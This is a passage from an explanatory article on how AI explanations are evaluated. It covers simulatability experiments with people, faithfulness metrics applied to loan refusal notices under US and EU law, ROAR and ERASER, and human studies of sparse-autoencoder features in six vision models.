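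The score is meaningless if the explanation gives away the output. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted output for the case it explains. If students had to predict the output for that same case, they could copy it and reach 100% accuracy, which would give a score of 29.26 points, without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. In their own tests, students always predicted the output for a different or edited case.

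Knowing the correct answer can also help people predict a model's output. The income model was right 83% of the time, so someone who knew people's incomes could predict most of its outputs without understanding it. Hase and Bansal therefore gave students new cases with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so anyone who always gave the correct answer would predict the model's output only half the time.

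*ALMANACS* (2023), a simulatability benchmark for language models, describes a related problem. If a model is usually right, an explanation that merely helps people find the right answer will raise the score, even if its writer knows nothing about the model's internals. *ALMANACS* also tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the explained ones, where a false account of the model is more likely to fail.

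Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on both models. Of the ten combinations, only LIME on the income model showed a clear improvement. When they split the results by test instead of by model, explanations based on a similar typical case raised accuracy by 9.5 points on edited cases. These were the only two of 20 comparisons to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one. The study was also small enough to miss real benefits.

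Asking people to rate an explanation cannot replace testing whether it helps them predict the model. Students rated a combination of four methods at 5.1 out of 7 for the income model, one of the highest ratings, but it raised their accuracy by only 0.33 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions, though they could not rule out a modest link.

### Whether simulatability leads to better decisions

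The same subtraction can measure whether an explanation improves decisions if accuracy means making the right decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's behavioural value as this accuracy with the explanation minus this accuracy without it. This value and the simulatability score need not agree. In the first flat experiment, showing the weights of the two-input model reduced people's error in predicting its output by $74,000, but their error in estimating sale prices rose by $1,000.

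Being able to predict a model helps people make a decision only if they can also tell when the model is wrong. For example, people who can predict that the invented X-ray model will flag a scanner's mark would also have to know that the mark is not a sign of disease. In the flat-price experiments, the people who predicted the model best apparently lacked the equivalent knowledge or did not use it.

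Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, probably because they added little to what people could already work out.

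*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of systems that predate generative AI. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

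The same researchers now maintain an automated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If performance follows a bell curve, the average result with AI would be better than about 70% of unaided results. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). In the flat experiments, people with a model also did better on ordinary flats than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

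AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the most encouraging evidence for explanations in the update, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. It compares different experiments, which may differ in their tasks or participants, and does not correct for multiple comparisons. A generative model's explanation may contain useful facts about the task, so people could benefit from it without understanding the model any better. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not report that explanations helped people and AI together do better than the stronger of the two alone.

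### How far the results apply

The main objection to measuring explainability this way is that the results depend on the participants and the task. Participants in the flat experiments were laypeople who received a fixed payment however well they did and had at most ten flats to practise on. An estate agent with money at stake might have spotted three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat immediately. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, like those in the flat experiments, benefited less from AI than other participants. The task may matter too. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points on income records but only 0.99 on film reviews, though different students took the two tests.

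Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that their results could differ with experts, other kinds of model or other tasks. But they argue that people's behaviour must define what counts as interpretable, because explanations are for people and designers' intuitions are unreliable. They themselves had wrongly expected visible weights to help people catch mistakes.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that visible workings would mislead radiologists or judges. But it applies equally to experiments in which explanations helped, and it doesn't justify trusting an untested count of inputs. The practical answer is to test explanations on their intended users doing the real task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim also consider the strongest evidence. Such tests appear rare. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites a conference paper whose title states that fewer than 1%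 of papers on explainable AI validate explainability with humans.

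## Three scores that disagree on why a loan was refused

Experiments with people show whether an explanation helps its users, but a helpful explanation can still be false. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually alter a model's inputs and record how its output changes, without involving human participants. Such measurements matter to lenders because the law entitles many unsuccessful applicants to the actual reasons for a refusal. But three of the best-known faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations in three different orders, so the reasons an applicant receives could depend on which score the lender used.

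### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders who refuse credit to state their principal reasons. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, partly on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. These reasons also help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors in their records.

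Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

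Regulation B does not prescribe a metric or a single method for choosing the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both suited to a scorecard that awards points for each factor. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The CFPB also allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

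Even these two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for credit history. People who only just pass average 18 and 24, and all applicants average 20 and 35. The applicant's larger gap is in income when compared with people who only just pass (8 points against 4), but in credit history when compared with all applicants (15 points against 10).

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025 but that the duty has not changed. A 2026 rule that narrowed other parts of Regulation B kept the notice requirement.

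The leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), concerned a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator turned a customer down because the company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

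The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

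An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. The customer could then have checked the company's explanation. The CJEU required a true explanation but not these disclosures, and it did not specify how to test whether an explanation is true.

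Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU, the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those made without one. Article 86 does not specify a metric either.

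It is unclear whether loan applicants can use Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet. In July, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the Act's timetable. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, apparently including Article 86. But the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set the main duties for them will not apply to credit assessment until 2 December 2027, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The right to an explanation depends on that classification, so it probably has little practical effect on lending before then.

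### Dividing a refusal among its causes

The CFPB's example methods assume each factor has its own points. In a boosted-tree model or a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the factors may not have separate points to compare. Lenders can instead use an attribution, which gives each input a number for its influence on one output.

A popular way to calculate attributions comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a loan, the calculation starts with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. It changes the reference applicant's factors to the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much each change moves the model's score. If factors interact, the result depends on the order of the changes, so a factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

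φⱼ = average over all orders of [score just after changing factor j − score just before]

These values always add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

In 2022, Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed using this method for refusal notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value and names the factors with the largest values. The score it divides among the factors is the log-odds of default, so a higher score counts against the applicant.

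Shanklin and colleagues use an invented applicant to show what can go wrong. A short credit history and high card balances together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The credit history adds nothing in the half of the possible orders where it changes before the balances, and 4 in the half where it changes after them. Its Shapley value is the average, 2, and the balances have the same value.

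A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications, which have values of 3 and 2.5. But correcting the card balances alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the applicant had missed approval by 3.5, lower balances would have been enough to change the decision, while correcting either named factor alone would not have been. The balances might even be wrong because of a clerical error, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them.

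Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would score both factors zero. Their Shapley values would be 2 each.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

All three scores compare an explanation with what the model does when its input changes. Let s(x) be the model's support for the output being explained, such as its estimated probability that the applicant should be refused.

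Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether attributions predict changes in the model's score:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a change subtracted from the input. The attributions predict that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its input. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. The evaluator chooses which changes to average over, and an infidelity of zero means that the attributions predicted the fall exactly for every one of them.

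Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. They evaluate a rationale, which picks out part of the input as the part that mattered and does not say how much each piece counted. If R is the rationale, then:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

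A low sufficiency score is good because the rationale alone supports the output almost as strongly as the full input does. A high comprehensiveness score is good because support for the output falls sharply when the rationale is removed. To apply these scores to an attribution, evaluators usually take the few inputs with the highest attribution values as the rationale.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case to prove that the three scores can disagree. Their model has four inputs, each either on or off. For a loan, these could be four adverse facts (A, B, C and D), all true of one applicant. "Removing" a fact means replacing it with its harmless reference value.

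| Adverse facts present | Model's score for refusal |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |

Dividing the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any rankings. Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions for this applicant, and the best result in each column is in bold.

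| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two facts | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The infidelity test here removes one fact at a time. Removing A lowers the score from 20 to 8, a fall of 12, and removing B, C or D lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 predicts these falls exactly. The attribution 2, 4, 3, 1 is wrong by 10 for A and by 1 for B and C. Its squared errors are 100, 1, 1 and 0, which average 25.5.

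The other two scores depend only on the top two facts. B and C alone give a score of 7, so their sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing C and D leaves A and B, which give a score of 1, so the comprehensiveness of C and D is 20 − 1 = 19. A notice with two reasons would name A and B, B and C, or C and D, depending on which of the three scores was used to choose the reasons.

Even the perfect result for infidelity holds only for changes to one fact at a time. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 implies that removing C and D together would lower the score by 3, but the actual fall is 19. An evaluator who removed pairs of facts would have found large errors in the attribution.

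Shanklin and colleagues designed this case to produce a disagreement, so it does not show how often the scores disagree in practice. But the scores also disagree for the applicant with the short credit history and high card balances, and that model contains only one interaction. The model's log-odds are 9.5 above the reference. Changing either the credit history or the balances alone lowers them by 4, so the attribution with zero infidelity ranks these two factors first. The pair with the best sufficiency is late payments and recent applications, which together supply 5.5 of the 9.5. The pair with the best comprehensiveness is late payments and either the credit history or the balances. Removing that pair lowers the log-odds by 7, because removing one of the interacting factors eliminates their whole joint effect.

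### What the explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not fully specified. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of factors or numbers does not make clear what that claim is. "C and D" could mean that the refusal depended on C and D, which comprehensiveness tests, or that C and D were enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 could be predictions of what would happen if each fact changed, or only a ranking. One of these claims can be true of a model when another is false.

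To make the differences explicit, Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness score by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form. For example, faithfulness correlation removes random groups of inputs and checks whether the model's output falls most for the groups with the largest total attribution. Another, PGU, alters the inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant and checks that the output stays about the same.

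They then apply this analysis to the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values. This is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure would therefore always get the highest possible score on that test, so its score would not be independent evidence that its reasons are the right ones. The bank would have to justify the choices behind the test.

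One of these choices is the reference applicant. A notice explains why a lender refused someone instead of approving them, and one of the methods the CFPB accepts compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. Compared with someone that strong, an applicant might appear to have failed because of a modest income, even though many people with the same income were approved.

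How to treat joint effects is harder to settle, and Regulation B does not settle it. Shapley values avoid counting the same joint effect in full for several factors, but they can also hide the one correction that would help an applicant most. The CJEU suggested that companies could tell people how a change in their data would alter the result. This fits better with the effects of actual changes than with Shapley values, though the Court was not choosing between them.

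The scores disagree partly because one number per input cannot express a joint effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score pairs of words, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. A lender could similarly give "short credit history combined with high card balances" as a single reason.

A rival view is that the scores disagree because some measure faithfulness badly. Shanklin and colleagues cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to scores for heatmaps and found that the scores did not measure the same thing. They also cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some faithfulness metrics are too unreliable for real use. If unreliability is the problem, the remedy is to test the scores, for instance by checking how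 often they rank faithful explanations above random ones.

The case with four facts is good evidence that better measurement would not remove every disagreement, because all three scores in it are exact rather than estimated. The evidence that the published scores share one idea of faithfulness is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues admit only scores that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight use those outputs to assess explanations. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject that standard. The two views are also compatible, because scores can be tests of different claims and some can still be poor tests of their own claim.

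### Deleting inputs and retraining the model

The best-known objection to some scores is that deleting inputs creates unnatural data. A sentence with missing words, or a photograph with grey squares, may be unlike anything the model learned from. If an evaluator replaces only some of a loan applicant's details, the result may be a person with no credit cards but large card balances. When the model's output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the strangeness of the input.

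In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, and replaced the highest-ranked share with a uniform average colour. They then trained a new network on the altered training images, so that it would be familiar with the replaced pixels. If the attribution method had found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

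On several large collections of photographs, many popular attribution methods did no better than random choice. The exceptions, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, combine the attributions from many slightly noisy copies of each image. Other ways of combining noisy copies took much more computation and brought no improvement. The experiments also showed that images contain a lot of redundant information. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a retrained network still classified about 63% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with about 77% for a network trained on the full images.

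This redundancy is also a problem for ROAR, because the retrained network is not the one being explained. The mark model, for example, relies on a scanner's mark in the corner of the X-ray. If researchers blanked out that corner in every X-ray and trained a new network, it could learn to use the lungs and reach the same F1 of 0.80. The corner would score as unimportant under ROAR, even though the original model used nothing else. ROAR therefore tests whether an explanation finds information that networks in general need for the task, so its scores depend on the data as much as on any one model.

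The new network can also learn from the blank areas. If researchers blanked out only the marks, a patch would appear on exactly the X-rays that had a mark, and the new network could use the patch instead. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training new networks for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed. A lender that has to explain one refusal by one model would learn little from it. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their analysis because it changes the model as well as the input.

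### F1 for highlighted words

Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, ERASER includes an F1 score for explanations. The benchmark combines seven collections of text in which people have highlighted the words that support the correct answer. Precision and recall are based on how many words the model's explanation shares with the highlighted text, just as SQuAD's are based on how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. A more lenient version compares whole phrases and counts two as a match if they overlap by at least half.

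Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive, and people highlight the words "acting is wonderful". The rationale "acting is wonderful throughout" has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. If the model relied instead on the "8/10" at the end of the review, the rationale "8/10" would be faithful but have an F1 of zero. Comprehensiveness would favour the faithful rationale, because deleting "8/10" would lower the model's support for its answer and deleting the praise for the acting would not.

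F1 therefore measures plausibility here, as comparisons with human annotations generally do, so DeYoung and colleagues report it separately from the two faithfulness scores. A high F1 is still useful if the aim is a model that relies on the same evidence as people, but someone has to establish separately that the model uses the words in its rationale.

The difference matters for refusal notices because one of their purposes is to discourage discrimination. Suppose experienced loan officers mark late payments as the obvious reason to refuse an application. A notice that named late payments would get a perfect F1 against their judgment, even if the model had refused the application because of where the applicant lived. A lender could therefore use F1 to select reasons that look innocent.

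### Scores for explanations of tabular models

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested explanations on the kind of data that lenders use. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets from the TabArena benchmark. They then explained individual predictions with three attribution methods:

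- **LIME**, which Hase and Bansal tested with students, fits its linear formula to slightly altered copies of the case.
- **Kernel SHAP** estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, because trying every order would take too long.
- **Feature Ablation** replaces one input at a time with its average value and records the change in the output.

They used two faithfulness scores. The faithfulness estimate runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the attributions agree with the changes in output when inputs are altered. Selectivity measures how quickly the output falls when inputs are replaced in order of their supposed importance, and lower scores are better. The table averages the results for the models with the lowest and highest F1 scores, on cases that all three models classified correctly.

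| Attribution method | Faithfulness estimate, F1 of 0.50–0.55 | Faithfulness estimate, F1 of 0.95–1.00 | Selectivity, F1 of 0.50–0.55 | Selectivity, F1 of 0.95–1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Feature Ablation scores far better than the other two methods on the faithfulness estimate, but all three score almost the same on selectivity. The explanations and predictions are the same in both cases, so scores can disagree about ordinary models as well as specially constructed ones.

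Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the score both alter inputs and measure the change in output. The case with the four adverse facts is an extreme example. Feature Ablation would produce exactly the attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 there, and the infidelity test repeated the same four removals, so its result had to be zero. LIME's poor results may also be due more to its settings than to the method. Pereira and colleagues fitted each formula to 200 altered copies, but one dataset had 1,776 inputs.

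Another score, stability, measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. LIME was generally the most stable method, despite its low faithfulness. Kernel SHAP was the least stable on average, while Feature Ablation was usually stable but had the most extreme failures. Stability matters in refusal notices because two nearly identical applicants should normally get the same reasons. But a lender could achieve perfect stability by giving every applicant the same two reasons, even though most of its notices would then be false.

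F1 was only weakly related to any of these scores. In the table, higher F1 goes with better faithfulness estimates for LIME and worse ones for Kernel SHAP. Explanations of models with higher F1 also tended to be less stable and to spread importance over more inputs. For Kernel SHAP, the average spread was equivalent to equal weights on about 15 inputs in the lowest F1 group and about 89 in the highest. A high F1 probably did not cause this, because each group contains different datasets, and those with more inputs had more complex explanations (a correlation of 0.71). A fairer test would compare models with different F1 scores on the same dataset.

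## Six vision models compared by 377 people

Faithfulness scores assess explanations of individual outputs. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) scored whole image models by how well people could recognise the patterns that a model's internal features respond to, then compared these scores with the models' performance. Newer general-purpose models mostly scored lower than an older kind of model. The researchers concluded that greater capability did not cause the lower scores, but six models are too few to establish that.

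### Counting the concepts in a network

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made probably the first comparison of this kind. They studied convolutional networks, whose layers contain units that each look for one learned pattern across the image. Their test images had labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, including colours, textures and objects such as lamps, and most of the labels marked exact pixels. For each unit, they marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5% and measured how well these matched each concept's labelled area:

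IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

A unit counts as a detector for the concept it matches best if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. IoU is TP/(TP + FP + FN), so it is F1 in another form, with F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The threshold of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.08, which is very lenient, but the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. In one network's last convolutional layer, people agreed with 71% of the automatic labels for units they could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

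Bau and colleagues then showed that a network's performance does not determine this score. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in that layer, which turned each unit into a blend of all the others. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives the same output for every image, so its F1 on any test is unchanged. But the number of concepts its units detected fell by 80%.

The count misses any pattern that nobody labelled, and it can be inflated by a layer's size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues tripled the units in one layer, many more detectors appeared, although the network's accuracy was half a point lower.

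### A forced choice that people could pass by elimination

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested units with human participants instead of a list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and the experiment covered 767 units from nine models.

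When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. This score varied little between models, even though their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The 80% came from the easiest possible test, in which the two new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, people did much worse.

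Colin and colleagues found another problem when they repeated the test on two of these models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B32, but replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range. Those images reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, people were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53% for ViT-B32. They could still learn from the weakly activating images. If those show corn, and one of the new images also shows corn, the other is the better guess.

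In the original test, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B32. But the two models tie at about 57% if each gain is instead divided by the points available above the baseline, which were 40 for ResNet-50 and 47 for ViT-B32. The control experiment is therefore a good reason not to rank the two models by their raw scores, but only weak evidence that ViT-B32 is more interpretable.

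### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Both earlier studies examined single units, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. This is possible if each feature is a particular combination of activity across many units, called a direction, and the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. Its first half, the encoder, converts the model's activity at one point into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, uses the list to rebuild the original activity:

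activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activity as accurately as possible with only a few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable pattern. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that nothing in this procedure guarantees that people will understand the features.

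Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and process them together. The two supervised models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

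The autoencoders found 3,840 features in ViT-S and 7,680 in each of the other five models, all from the last layer. With randomly chosen features, the study might have compared a traffic-light feature in one model with a background texture in another, so the researchers used the same ImageNet images for all six. They attached a simple classifier to each model and chose the features that contributed most to the classifier's answer for each image. They excluded features that were active on most images, since these do not represent a specific concept. This left between 545 features (CLIP) and 1,305 (ViT-B) per model.

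### Pointing to a feature and describing it

About 440 people took part online, and the analysis covers the 377 who passed the attention checks. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active, and an artificial image generated to activate the feature as much as possible. They then did one of two tasks.

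The first task measured localizability, which is how well people can predict where a feature will be active. Participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to appear. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap for that photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let m be the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is:

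s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 60% of the pixels are below the average, and someone clicks on a pixel higher than 90% of the others. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875. A click on a pixel higher than only 30% of the others would score 0.25.

Colin and colleagues call this score chance-anchored because a click on a pixel of average value always gets 0.5. But random clicks would average 0.45 in the example, and 0.35 if 80% of the pixels were below average. The score is therefore somewhat too low for features that are active in only a small area, because most of their pixels are below average.

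The second task measured nameability, which the revised version of the paper calls semanticity. Participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers cropped the nine photographs around the point where the feature was most active, then used CLIP to calculate how closely the description matched each crop. The score is the average similarity, which in practice ranges from 0.13 to 0.35. A description of a different feature would score about 0.19.

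When descriptions are scored against cropped photographs, specific ones score higher than general ones. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against the full photographs, but against the crops "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.261.

### What the six models scored

The table gives the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100. The "second method" column gives scores for the same clicks against heatmaps made in a different way.

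| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Localizability, second method | Semanticity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
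| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

ViT-B had clearly higher localizability than all four foundation models, which are about its size. The smaller ViT-S scored less than a point higher than CLIP and DINOv3, and lower than both with the second kind of heatmap. The paper's first version states that every foundation model was less interpretable than the supervised ones. The revised version limits the comparison to supervised models of the same size, which is more defensible.

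ViT-S's semanticity score is 0.084 above the chance level of 0.19, a third more than SigLIP's 0.063, although the raw scores look almost identical. Using CLIP as the judge might have favoured CLIP's own features, so Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models that can compare text with images. The two supervised models came first and second every time, and SigLIP always came last. CLIP fell from third to fifth with one of the other judges.

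Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest localizability and the second-lowest semanticity. Across the six models, the ranking by confidence was almost unrelated to the ranking by localizability. As in Hase and Bansal's study, people's own ratings poorly reflected what they had understood.

### Whether capability and interpretability are unrelated

Colin and colleagues correlated the two interpretability scores with the models' performance on three tasks: naming the main object in a photograph (ImageNet classification), labelling every pixel (segmentation), and working out which parts of an image belong to the same object (perceptual grouping). They also tested other properties of the models, and the last rows of the table show two of these.

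| Property of the model | Correlation with localizability | Correlation with semanticity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 (p = 0.33) | −0.60 (p = 0.21) |
| Segmentation | −0.54 (p = 0.27) | −0.77 (p = 0.07) |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 (p = 0.82) | 0.09 (p = 0.87) |
| Concentration of feature activity | 0.91 (p = 0.01) | 0.99 (p < 0.001) |
| Agreement with people on broad similarity | 0.84 (p = 0.04) | 0.85 (p = 0.03) |

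None of the correlations with performance is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that performance and interpretability are largely independent. But with six models, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. The correlation between segmentation and semanticity is large, at −0.77 (p = 0.072), and its rough 95% confidence interval is −0.97 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with both an almost perfect trade-off and no relationship. All four correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, but because they come from the same six models, they are weaker evidence of a trade-off than four independent results would be.

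As a robustness check, Colin and colleagues also ranked the models by localizability with the second kind of heatmap. They describe this ranking as highly correlated with the original (0.714, p = 0.11), although they treat a stronger correlation, −0.77, as showing no link.

There is better support for the more modest claim that high capability neither guarantees interpretable features nor rules them out. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet, but their localizability is roughly eight points lower. DINOv3 is one of the most capable models in the group and has nearly the same localizability as CLIP. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* is even stronger evidence against a fixed link between capability and interpretability, because the original and rotated networks perform exactly the same. But that result applies to single units. A sparse autoencoder is not tied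 to single units, so it could in principle find the same features before and after the rotation.

Earlier studies report different relationships between accuracy and interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship when people learned about units from photographs, and a possible decline when they learned from artificial images. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on a new task, recognising human actions. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, also argue that the two can improve together. These studies measure different things, so their results do not directly contradict one another. For example, a network can contain many detectors for known concepts even if its typical feature is hard for people to recognise.

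### Why concentrated features might be easier to understand

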